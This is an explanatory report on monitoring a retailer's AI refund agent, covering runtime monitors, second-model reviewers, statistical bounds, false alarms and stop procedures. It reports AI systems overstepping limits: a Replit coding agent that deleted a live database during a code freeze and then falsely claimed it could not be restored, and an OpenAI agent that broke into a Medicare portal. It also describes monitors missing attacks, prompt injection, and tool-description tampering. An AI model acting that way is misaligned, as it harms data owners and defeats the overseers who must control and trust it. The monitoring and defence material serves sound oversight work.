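Ferrando tested the architecture on a workflow that repairs computer faults and sends reports. One monitor checked that each repair followed a recent enough approval and backup. Another checked the destination and text of each report. The tests contained 34 decisions, six of them unsafe. Without monitors, all six unsafe actions went ahead. Each monitor alone let two through, but together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe actions.

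Ferrando also tested the monitor with too little information. When he removed the label identifying each event's fault, the monitor accepted an approval for one fault as justification for a report about another. When the monitor received data from the connection to tools but not the approvals inside the workflow, it blocked both legitimate reports. The refund agent also needs a case number on every event, so that a lookup of one customer's order cannot justify a refund to another customer.

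Scripts chose the actions in these tests, so the results show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how often it would protect a real agent. The protection also covers only actions that pass through an adapter, and only if checks and effects happen in sequence. If two refunds for the same order reach the duplicate check at the same moment, both may pass. If events fail to reach a monitor, AgenticRV marks that monitor as out of sync and does not rely on its outdated record of the case.

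### Fixed rules, anomaly detection and a second model

Fixed rules are fast, and anyone can read them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides policies for agents into four classes, which the refund agent illustrates well:

- A rule about the current call alone, such as "no refund above £50".
- A rule that connects the call to earlier data, such as "pay only the card found in the order lookup".
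- A rule with a time limit, such as "the lookup must be less than ten minutes old".
- A judgement about the meaning of free text, such as "the explanation must not mislead the customer", which lies outside what this kind of rule can check.

Rules that check only the form of a tool call run quickly, but they can easily miss wrong calls that are correctly formatted. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model. One of its rules reacted to repeated errors from tools. When the researchers inserted wrong but correctly formatted calls into 374 runs, that rule fired in 3.2% of them. It had fired in 3.5% of the same tasks without the inserted calls, so it did not detect the errors. Catching an error such as a refund of £23 that should have been £32 would require a rule that compares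 the amount with the order.

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, so nobody has to foresee the exact fault. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses an established method called CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which adds up small deviations until their total is large. Suppose the retailer normally gets two complaints a day about refunds and allows one extra for chance. Each day it adds the number of complaints above three to a running total, or subtracts the number below three, and never lets the total fall below zero. Four days with 4, 4, 5 and 4 complaints bring the total to 1, 2, 4 and 5. A single day with five complaints brings it only to 2, and two normal days bring it back to zero.

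The method needs a stable baseline. After Christmas, for example, returns of unwanted presents would raise the total even if the agent were working correctly. Detectors that learn from examples can perform badly for a similar reason. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier system, trained on 35,000 artificial runs, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

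Unlike rules, a second model can judge what a tool call means. Anthropic's automatic reviewer checks each tool call before a coding agent makes it and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers had faced. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would not have prevented the other 11%, although he agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe.

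In a separate trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. A second model also costs money on every call, and a hidden instruction that worked on the agent may work on the second model too.

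A sensible combination uses simple rules to decide what a second model reads. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a design in which agents send their events to a separate logging environment, fixed rules select certain pending actions, and a second model reviews those actions before they go ahead. The retailer could apply rules to every payment and use CUSUM for complaints. A second model could then read only the notices that contain a name, address or order number missing from the lookup. That would leave misleading explanations to the clerks' weekly sample, which seems acceptable when the agent writes just one sentence per notice.

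### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the retailer can log it as part of the plan. This reasoning is useful for diagnosing errors. If the reasoning for three wrong refunds includes "the customer says it was late, so the policy applies", the likely cause is a badly worded policy. The reasoning can also give an early warning, because an agent may write down a bad plan before carrying it out.

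But IMDA cautions that written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An agent may write a sensible argument that had little to do with its choice, or leave out what influenced that choice. Troubling reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but reassuring reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Where an agent's reasoning is missing from the log, some tools reconstruct it from the inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues note in their log survey that the result is an inference rather than a record, so an investigator should label it as an inference.

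The same caution applies to anything an agent writes about permission. Ferrando's design accepts an approval only from the system that granted it, not from a model's statement that someone approved the action.

### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked into how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories from them. The centre then held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. By following citations and participants' suggestions, the team enlarged its collection to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into six categories,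 and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same ones:

| Category | What it asks | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong refunds and refusals in the weekly sample |
| **Operational** | Is the service consistent? | Failed calls, delays, gaps in the log |
| **Human factors** | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand the notices |
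| **Security** | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Refused calls, hidden instructions in emails |
| **Compliance** | Does it follow laws and rules? | Refusals of money that customers are owed |
| **Large-scale impacts** | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers get refused more often |

The retailer's nine signals cover the first five categories reasonably well. They would not show whether the agent refuses customers with poor English more often than others, because each refusal might look defensible by itself. Someone would have to compare refusal rates between groups of customers, which may require personal data that the retailer does not hold.

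The study's main finding is that experts agree on the need for monitoring but lack validated methods, settled best practice and even common terms. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also asked what to do after finding an anomaly. The study collects experts' views and does not test any method, so a retailer cannot use it to determine which signals work best. It does give the retailer reason to doubt a vendor's claim that its dashboard meets an accepted standard.

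Fragmented logs were a barrier to operational monitoring. When a system's parts run in different places, their records are hard to collect and put in sequence. For example, if the clock in the refund agent's payment system is ten seconds slow, the log may show a refund before the order lookup that justified it, and a rule that requires the lookup to come first will raise a false alarm.

Rao and colleagues list more gaps for human factors than for any other category. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which could mean researchers have neglected them. Organisations often know little about who uses a system, what those people intend, or how the system changes their behaviour. Asking people directly has limits. One participant expected automated surveys to reach almost nobody, or only "people who are unhappy".

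Participants raised two further problems that can affect any list of signals. The first is the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easy to find, which for an agent usually means measuring speed and cost. The second is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the retailer rewards the head of customer service for a low error count, she has a reason to discourage clerks from looking hard for errors.

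### Privacy and the cost of logging everything

Storing the refund agent's logs would cost very little, but paying clerks to read them would use up most of the weekly saving of £1,250. At two minutes for each of the 2,000 weekly refunds, the work would take about 67 hours and cost £1,000. Checks by software are much cheaper. In Ferrando's measurements, the first monitor added 0.4 milliseconds to a very simple workflow, though it did no real analysis. Using a second model adds a charge for every call it reads.

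Complete logs also create a second copy of customers' emails, addresses and purchases, which engineers can often read even if they have no access to the order database. A thief could steal from the log the same data that the matching software was built to protect. Rao and colleagues report that experts worry someone can identify people even from a log without names, by using the times and details of their activity.

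The retailer can reduce this by giving each monitor only the data it needs. The monitor that checks refund amounts needs the price and the payment, but not the customer's address. For the check on notices, the log can record "address matches account" instead of the address. AgenticRV supports this, but Ferrando shows that removing too much data can make a monitor useless. A monitor that checks where a report is going needs the destination, or at least a trustworthy label for it.

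Terminal 3's payroll agent goes further by working with reference codes while salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware. According to IMDA, the hardware also supports a tamper-proof record of every step, including blocked actions. The refund agent can't fully copy this design because it has to read customers' emails to decide on refunds, and customers put personal details in them.

Keeping records that nobody can delete may also conflict with a customer's legal right to have personal data erased. One solution is to keep the permanent log under a case number and store names and emails separately, with their own deletion date. After that date, the retailer can still prove that the agent refunded £32 on order 4471 and show which rules the refund passed. But it can no longer reread the complaint to judge whether the refund was right, so before then clerks have to finish their rechecks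 and investigators have to copy any emails they need.

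## How much the monitoring data can show

By 30 June, clerks will have rechecked about 4,800 of the refund agent's payments. Suppose they find no notice that contains another customer's details. That result would support a much weaker claim than "the agent doesn't leak data", which is what the head of customer service will want to tell the operations director. The committee can calculate how much weaker with one short formula.

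### What a clean record proves

If each refund has the same true chance p of a leak, independent of the others, the chance that n refunds contain no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is therefore very unlikely if p is large. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run of n clean refunds would happen only 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For any n above about 30, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

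For 4,800 clean refunds, the bound is 3/4,800, or 1 in 1,600. The agent makes 2,000 refunds a week, so nearly six months of clean rechecks cannot rule out an average of one leak a week.

The statistician Hanley explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* says every surgeon should learn it. Drug companies also use it, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial.

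Suppose the committee wants to show that leaks happen in fewer than 1 refund in 10,000. That takes 30,000 checked refunds with no leaks, or 15 weeks if someone checks every refund. If clerks check only 5%, or 100 a week, they need 300 weeks, nearly six years. A single leak among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound on the leak rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

The rarer the harm, the less practical this becomes. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a RAND Corporation calculation for self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the same arithmetic, 3 divided by the target rate.

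### When 3/n is too optimistic

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule requires independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. It also matters whether the checks would have found a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of the phrase "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

If a check catches only a fraction of leaks, the bound becomes 3 divided by n times that fraction. The retailer can then compare different checks, here with invented catch rates:

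| Check | Refunds checked | Leaks caught among those | Weeks to reach 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check of everything | 100% | 100% | 15 |
| Software scan of every notice | 100% | 50% | 30 |
| Clerks, current sample | 10% | 90% | 167 |
| Clerks, smaller sample | 5% | 100% | 300 |

The scan does well in this table even though it misses half the leaks, but its misses are not random. If it never recognises a reworded address, 30 clean weeks are no evidence that reworded addresses aren't leaking, and the bound covers only the kinds of leak the scan can detect. The clerks are slower but can notice things that nobody programmed a scan to find. However, their catch rate may be well below 90%. If they did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, 30,000 clean refunds would support a bound of only about 1 in 1,360.

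Failures also tend to come in groups. For example, every refund on a merged account may leak, while refunds on other accounts are safe. If the 30,000 refunds went to 10,000 customers, the retailer has tested only 10,000 accounts for this fault, so the bound is 3 in 10,000 accounts. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models' errors are correlated. Adding a second model to check the first may therefore help less than it seems, because both may well misread the same email in the same way.

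The probability may not stay constant either. Customers can share a trick that gets money out of the agent, and the supplier can replace the model. On a strict reading, the count restarts with each new model. If the supplier updates the model every 13 weeks, the retailer never gets beyond 26,000 refunds on one version, so the bound never falls below about 1 in 8,700, even if every refund is checked perfectly.

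Discarding all the old evidence after a model update seems excessive, since the update does not change the payment system or the software that opens only one customer's orders. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a safety researcher argues that a clean record should be judged by how much it adds to engineers' existing confidence. Confidence after safe operation, he writes, "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". The refund agent's restriction to one account is probably better evidence against mass leaks than any number of rechecks the clerks could finish by June.

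### Forty-two alerts a week

Monitoring every case with software solves the sampling problem, but when breaches are rare, most of the flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1 refund in 1,000 seriously breaks the refund policy, and a monitor catches 90% of these breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other refunds. Only about 1 in 23 flagged refunds would be a serious breach.

A week's 2,000 refunds contain two breaches, and the monitor catches 1.8 of them on average. It also flags 2% of the 1,998 good refunds, or about 40. Clerks therefore get about 42 alerts a week, of which fewer than two on average are real, even though the monitor classifies 98% of refunds correctly.

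A clerk who has cleared twenty false alerts in a row will expect the next one to be false, and will usually be right. The testers in Anthropic's study got worse within a single session, and the retailer's clerks would see runs of false alerts every week. If they dismiss half of the real alerts, the monitor's 90% catch rate becomes 45% in practice. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alerts but miss more breaches.

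Staged review avoids part of this trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's two-stage automatic reviewer. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two together wrongly flagged 0.4%.

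At those rates, the retailer's first stage would produce about 172 alerts a week, but clerks would see fewer than ten, and about one in six of those would be real. The retailer would also miss more breaches. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

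Error rates also depend on the cases tested. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test designed to make permitted and forbidden targets easy to confuse. The same product let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. A retailer cannot take either figure from a coding tool and apply it to refunds. It has to test the monitor with planted breaches, as it can test its clerks. Such testing seems to be rare. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops called the uncertainty in monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

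### Detecting a gradual rise in errors

Under the refund agent's approval record, the risk owner must investigate if clerks find three or more wrong refunds among the week's 200. At the accepted error rate of 0.5%, they should find one on average, but chance alone will produce three or more in about 8% of weeks. Over the 24 weeks of the approval, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 86%. That is tolerable when the response is an investigation, but too high for a rule that shuts the agent down.

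Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a common way of monitoring the models that companies use to grade other models' work, which is to repeat an ordinary statistical test after every new result. Each test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and those chances add up. On data in which nothing changed, this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

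A sequential test limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often anyone checks the results. The retailer could start with a score of 1 and raise an alarm if the score reaches 20. Each wrong refund that the clerks find multiplies the score by 4, because a wrong refund is four times as likely at an error rate of 2% as at 0.5%. Each correct refund multiplies it by 0.985, because a correct refund is slightly less likely at the higher error rate (98% against 99.5%). If the error rate is still 0.5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

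A week with one wrong refund cuts the score to about a fifth, and a week with three multiplies it by about 3.2. Three weeks in a row with three wrong refunds each would therefore take the score from 1 to 3.2, then 10, then 33. The alarm goes off in the third week, even though no single week looks dramatic. Five wrong refunds in one week would set it off immediately.

A long period of good performance pushes the score close to zero, which delays the alarm if the agent gets worse later. CUSUM, the running total that the retailer could use for complaints, avoids this problem because it never falls below its starting point. But it will eventually raise a false alarm, so it doesn't have the 1-in-20 guarantee. Its users can only choose how rarely false alarms happen.

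The alarm does not identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the change may lie in the users' requests, the model, its tools or the rules on what it should refuse. If the retailer uses a second model to check refunds, the change may also lie in that checker, because its supplier has updated it. Li's remedy is to keep a fixed set of old cases with answers from people and have the current checker regrade some of them at regular intervals. Because the cases never change, a shift in their scores can only come from the checker. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the checker, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

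An alarm may also need new settings after a model update. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned detectors on one model and used them unchanged on two others. A CUSUM detector found 6 of 18 gradual changes on one of these and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler rule found more, but on one of the models it also raised an alarm in 6 of 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

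### Loss before the agent stops

The statistics so far concern how soon the retailer learns of a problem. What the delay costs depends on how fast the agent acts:

loss = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per action

If a fault makes the agent pay ten wrong £50 refunds a minute, and the exposure window (the time until the refunds stop) is 30 minutes, the retailer loses 10 × 30 × £50 = £15,000.

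It helps to divide the window into parts. Perhaps the alert takes 10 minutes to fire, the duty manager takes 15 to notice it, and disabling the login takes 5. A better detector that fires in 5 minutes would save £2,500. Sending the alert to the manager's phone, so that she notices it in 3 minutes, would save £6,000 and is probably much cheaper.

She should also stop the agent before trying to diagnose the fault, because diagnosis is slow and often fails. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites research in which automated methods, given records of failed runs, identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

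A cap on the daily total limits the loss without detecting bad refunds, because the payment system only has to add up what it pays. The approval record has a weekly limit but no daily one, so at this speed the agent would reach its weekly maximum of £100,000 in 200 minutes. On an ordinary day the agent pays about 290 refunds, perhaps £5,800 in total. If the payment system is set to pay no more than £8,000 a day, a fault can cost at most £8,000 that day, even if every monitor fails.

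The cap also has drawbacks. After Christmas, the agent might have £10,000 of legitimate refunds to pay in a day, and staff would have to handle the last £2,000. The cap also resets each morning, so if nobody noticed a fault over a three-day weekend, the agent could wrongly pay out £24,000. Somebody still has to find the fault, but the cap gives them hours to do it instead of minutes.

### When monitoring reduces risk

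Monitoring measures the residual risk, but it lowers that risk only if the monitor can detect the harm and someone who can stop it in time or reverse it actually does so.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, met the first condition but failed the third. On 1 August 2012, a router running discontinued code began sending wrong orders to the stock market. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Staff did not act on the emails, which had not been designed as alerts. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that it was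 not linked to order entry. Orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault.

The refund agent's harms meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Harm | Detectable? | Stoppable or reversible? | What monitoring does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway refunds, ten a minute | Yes, from the totals, within minutes | Yes, by disabling the login | Reduces the loss |
| Matching fault that exposes many customers | Often, after the first few notices | Later notices, but not the first | Reduces part of the harm |
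| One wrong £20 refund | If it falls in the weekly sample | Rarely; the money is gone | Measures the error rate |
| One notice that reveals a neighbour's address | Sometimes | No | Measures, unless software holds the notice first |

The committee can estimate the reduction for the second row. Suppose a matching fault would expose customers at a steady rate for three weeks and cost £52,000 in total. If the scan has a 60% chance of catching it and the manager then stops the agent after one day, the expected cost falls to about £22,300. If the alert goes unread for ten days, the expected cost is about £35,700. If nobody reads it, the cost remains £52,000, plus the price of the scan.

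Measurement also lowers risk in the long run, because the retailer can use the error rate to improve the agent. But an improvement, like any other planned safeguard, counts only once it works. Until then, the operations director is accepting as many wrong refunds as he would without the clerks' rechecks, though he has better information about them.

Knowing that someone is watching may make dishonest customers behave better, but that is a poor reason to trust the agent. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) observe in *RATION* that ordinary access controls rely on audits and real-world consequences to deter abuse, and on people acting at a limited speed. They argue that neither condition holds for AI agents, and they propose a system that intervenes while the agent is working.

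### Limits that add up over a task

Du and colleagues, from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, published RATION in October 2026 as a defence mainly against prompt injection. It keeps a running count of what the agent does during a task, because a series of permitted actions can add up to harm. In their example, a planted instruction makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

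RATION combines two kinds of limit. Some come from the user's request, such as "email only Alice" or "spend at most $200", and a language model turns these into rules before the task starts. The others come from attack-free runs of similar tasks in the past. RATION allows only the tools that those runs used, and it sets thresholds for the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs, so about 19 in 20 of them stayed within it.

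If the agent breaks a rule from the request or tries a tool that is not on the list, RATION blocks the call. If the agent crosses one of the thresholds, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the original request and consider whether it needs this action. The threshold then rises to 1.5 times its old value and the agent may propose the same call again, so the threshold slows the agent down but doesn't set a firm maximum. If the refund agent normally needs at most six calls per case, for example, RATION would hold the seventh, but an agent that persists could continue to nine calls before the next interruption, then to 13.

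Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks, some with attacks and some without:

| Test collection | Successful attacks, without RATION | With RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, without RATION | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

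The customer service tasks in DTap, which include refunds, are closest to the retailer's case. RATION reduced successful attacks on these tasks from 40.6% to 4.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 94.4% to 92.5%. It did worse on coding tasks, where 35.3% of attacks still succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks while under attack. RATION also uses more computing. On DTap's telecom tasks, the agent with RATION processed about a third more text than the agent alone.

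Most of the protection came from the rules taken from the request and the list of tools, rather than the thresholds. When Du and colleagues switched the controls on one at a time, the rules cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the list of tools cut it to 5.9%. The thresholds cut it to 1.4%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. On the telecom tasks, the thresholds stopped no further attacks. A retailer with limited time should therefore write down the exact limits first.

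The thresholds may be more useful when nobody is attacking. In another test, a web page the agent needed was missing. Without a defence, the agent looked in places the user had not authorised in 83.3% of runs, and with RATION it never did. There were only 12 runs, so by the exact formula for a clean record, the true rate with RATION could still be as high as 22%.

Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better, succeeding in up to 15.7% of the telecom tasks by tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools. One altered description made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80.00. RATION checks tool calls, not what the agent tells the user, so it did not detect the error. Restoring the original descriptions before each task reduced the attackers' success rate to 1.2%.

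A new agent has few past runs to use for setting thresholds. Du and colleagues tried using invented requests instead. This hardly changed the security results, but the share of ordinary tasks completed on ASB dropped from 80% to 48%. The retailer could use its 1,000 test requests, which came from real customers.

The retailer would then have to decide who responds when the agent crosses a threshold. About one ordinary case in twenty exceeds a 95th-percentile limit, which means around 100 cases a week for each quantity. Automatically asking the agent to reconsider takes little effort, but sending all of those cases to clerks would recreate the problem of the 42 alerts. Du and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile for anyone who wants fewer interruptions, which would leave about 20 cases a week. According to Anthropic, Claude Code instead stops the agent and hands over to a person after three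 blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. For refunds, the retailer could let the agent reconsider once and send the case to staff if the agent crosses the limit again.

RATION's counts also restart with each task. If 300 emails each used the same trick to get an undeserved £50 refund, every case would look normal, but the total loss would be £15,000. Catching this requires tracking the total across all customers, as the daily cap does.

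## When an approval is restricted, suspended or renewed

Caps and thresholds give the retailer time to respond to a fault, but someone still has to decide, often at an inconvenient hour, whether to hold one case, stop the agent or reconvene the committee.

### From a complaint to the committee

Suppose that at 9.10 pm on Saturday 6 March a customer replies to a refund notice that mentions a garden chair she never bought and a street in another town. The agent normally reads customers' replies first, so the retailer uses ordinary software to forward any message about someone else's order to the duty operations manager.

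The manager starts with triage, judging how serious an alert is and how quickly to act. She sees that the chair belongs to another customer's order, and under the approval record one such notice is enough to stop the agent. She should stop it even if she is unsure, because the agent makes only about 12 refunds an hour, so stopping it for an hour over a false alarm would keep about a dozen customers waiting.

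She disables the agent's login at 9.18 because a matching fault could also make it judge claims against the wrong person's orders. She could hold just this case for a clerk if she knew that the fault affected only one customer, or remove the agent's notice tool and let it continue deciding refunds if she knew that only the notices were affected.

On Sunday the security lead finds the cause. The list that keeps merged accounts away from the agent dates from January, and clerks have merged another 40 accounts since. The agent has handled emails from six of those accounts, and two of its notices disclosed a stranger's purchases and address. The team copies the logs before anyone separates the accounts, because separating them would overwrite some of the evidence.

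The retailer cannot recall the two notices, but it can ask the recipients to delete them, and it can tell the people whose details they contain. UK data protection law also requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer therefore has until Tuesday evening, and it may report what it knows first and send the rest later.

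The committee meets on Tuesday. It can recommend restoring the approval, restricting it, leaving it suspended or withdrawing it. The retailer had rated a disclosure as major but unlikely, which made it a medium risk. After two disclosures in eight weeks, "possible" is more accurate than "unlikely", and that makes the risk high on the Australian matrix. The operations director has no authority to accept a high risk, so the team has to make the matching software check for mergers before every session and test the repair, rather than just promise to fix the list. The agent restarts on Wednesday, after staff have made about 1,000 refunds by hand at a cost of £1,000.

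### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

IMDA matches the intervention to the alert. A person can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while a higher-priority alert may require a temporary halt until someone has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, the framework suggests terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. The retailer could apply these levels as follows:

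| Event | Level | First response | Who may act | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong refunds in a week's sample | Scheduled review | Investigate by the next working day; the agent keeps running | Risk owner | No restart needed |
| Hidden instructions in one email | Scheduled review, with the case on hold | Send the case to a clerk | Software | Clerk decides the case |
| No test event in the log for ten minutes | Temporary halt | Pause all the agent's payments | Software | Duty manager, once the log and the payment totals agree |
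| One notice with another customer's details | Temporary halt | Disable the login | Duty manager | Operations director, after a tested repair |
| An outsider controls the agent, or it has exposed many customers | Termination and fallback | Disable the login, block the agent at the payment system, hand the work to staff | Duty manager or security lead | Nobody, without a new approval |

More people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it, because a mistaken restart exposes customers to the fault again, while a mistaken stop wastes some staff time. The head of customer service should not restart the agent alone after a serious fault, because her department loses £1,250 in savings each week it is off.

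The retailer also needs a rule for when nobody answers an alert. IMDA recommends denying actions by default if human supervisors are unreachable. For example, if the duty manager has not acknowledged a serious alert within 15 minutes, the payment system could stop accepting the agent's requests.

### What continues after the stop

OpenAI offers developers a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop it. The review runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the service raises a concern. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. An alert that marks a request as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the work stopped.

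Coverage also depends on how the developer connects to the model. Some connections allow both monitoring and automatic stopping, others allow only alerts, and one older type has neither. A reviewer who reads "monitored by the supplier" in an application should ask which type of connection the team uses.

Suspending the refund agent could leave some of its effects in place. Disabling its login may block new sessions but let an open one continue until its temporary pass expires. Refunds the payment system has already accepted will still go out, and customers will still have the notices they were sent. Any address the agent copied into a shared file would stay there. If it had sent a message to a courier's agent, that agent could keep acting on the message.

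OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically after a stop. Ordinary software often repeats a failed request, which here would restart the behaviour that someone had just stopped. OpenAI also tells developers to keep the records of requests and tool calls, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

A rehearsal shows how much of this the retailer has missed. Early one Sunday, staff could queue 20 test refunds, disable the login and count how many the payment system still pays. Suppose the last one goes out 26 minutes later. In a real fault with ten wrong £50 refunds a minute, the retailer would lose £13,000 in that time unless a daily cap stopped the payments first. A second switch in the payment system would fix this, but without the drill the duty manager might discover the need for it during an emergency.

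The drill should include the people who take over from the agent. IMDA warns that staff can forget how to do critical work by hand once an agent does it for them. A clerk who has not decided a refund request since January may need much longer than four minutes for the first few.

### The deleted database at SaaStr

An agent can keep acting when the only thing stopping it is an instruction, as a small company found in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies.

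The agent wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked, so in the end he lost mostly time. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and announced work on easier restores and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. The separation is the most important change because it replaces an instruction to the agent with a limit on what the agent can do. The case also gives a retailer reason to test its backups before launch, and to check the database itself, rather than rely on the agent's answer, to find out whether a deletion is reversible.

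### Eighty-four days before Australia knew

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

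| Event | Date (Australian Eastern time) | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5 am | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | Almost 36 hours |
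| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |

The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day.

In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The team had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The damage seems limited, but for 84 days the agency did not know that its portal had a weakness that someone else could have used.

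OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access involving several government websites and for the handling of the response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send the agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

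This was internal training and evaluation rather than an approved deployment, but it tests most parts of the response. OpenAI had the records it needed, but its staff found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which began after another OpenAI incident in July. If nobody examines a log for weeks, it can only help explain harm afterwards.

An earlier alert seems possible. Research agents routinely visit new destinations, but they less often try and fail to reach non-public data. IMDA lists attempted unauthorised access as one example of when to stop an agent and call a supervisor. If OpenAI had halted the agent after its attempt on the health institute, it might never have reached the Medicare portal.

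OpenAI spent at least 29 days preparing its account, and faster detection would not have shortened that time. The retailer should set a deadline for telling outsiders, counted from when someone first suspects harm, and allow the first message to be incomplete. Its approval record should also name a contact at the payment company, the model supplier and each courier, with a phone number that works at weekends.

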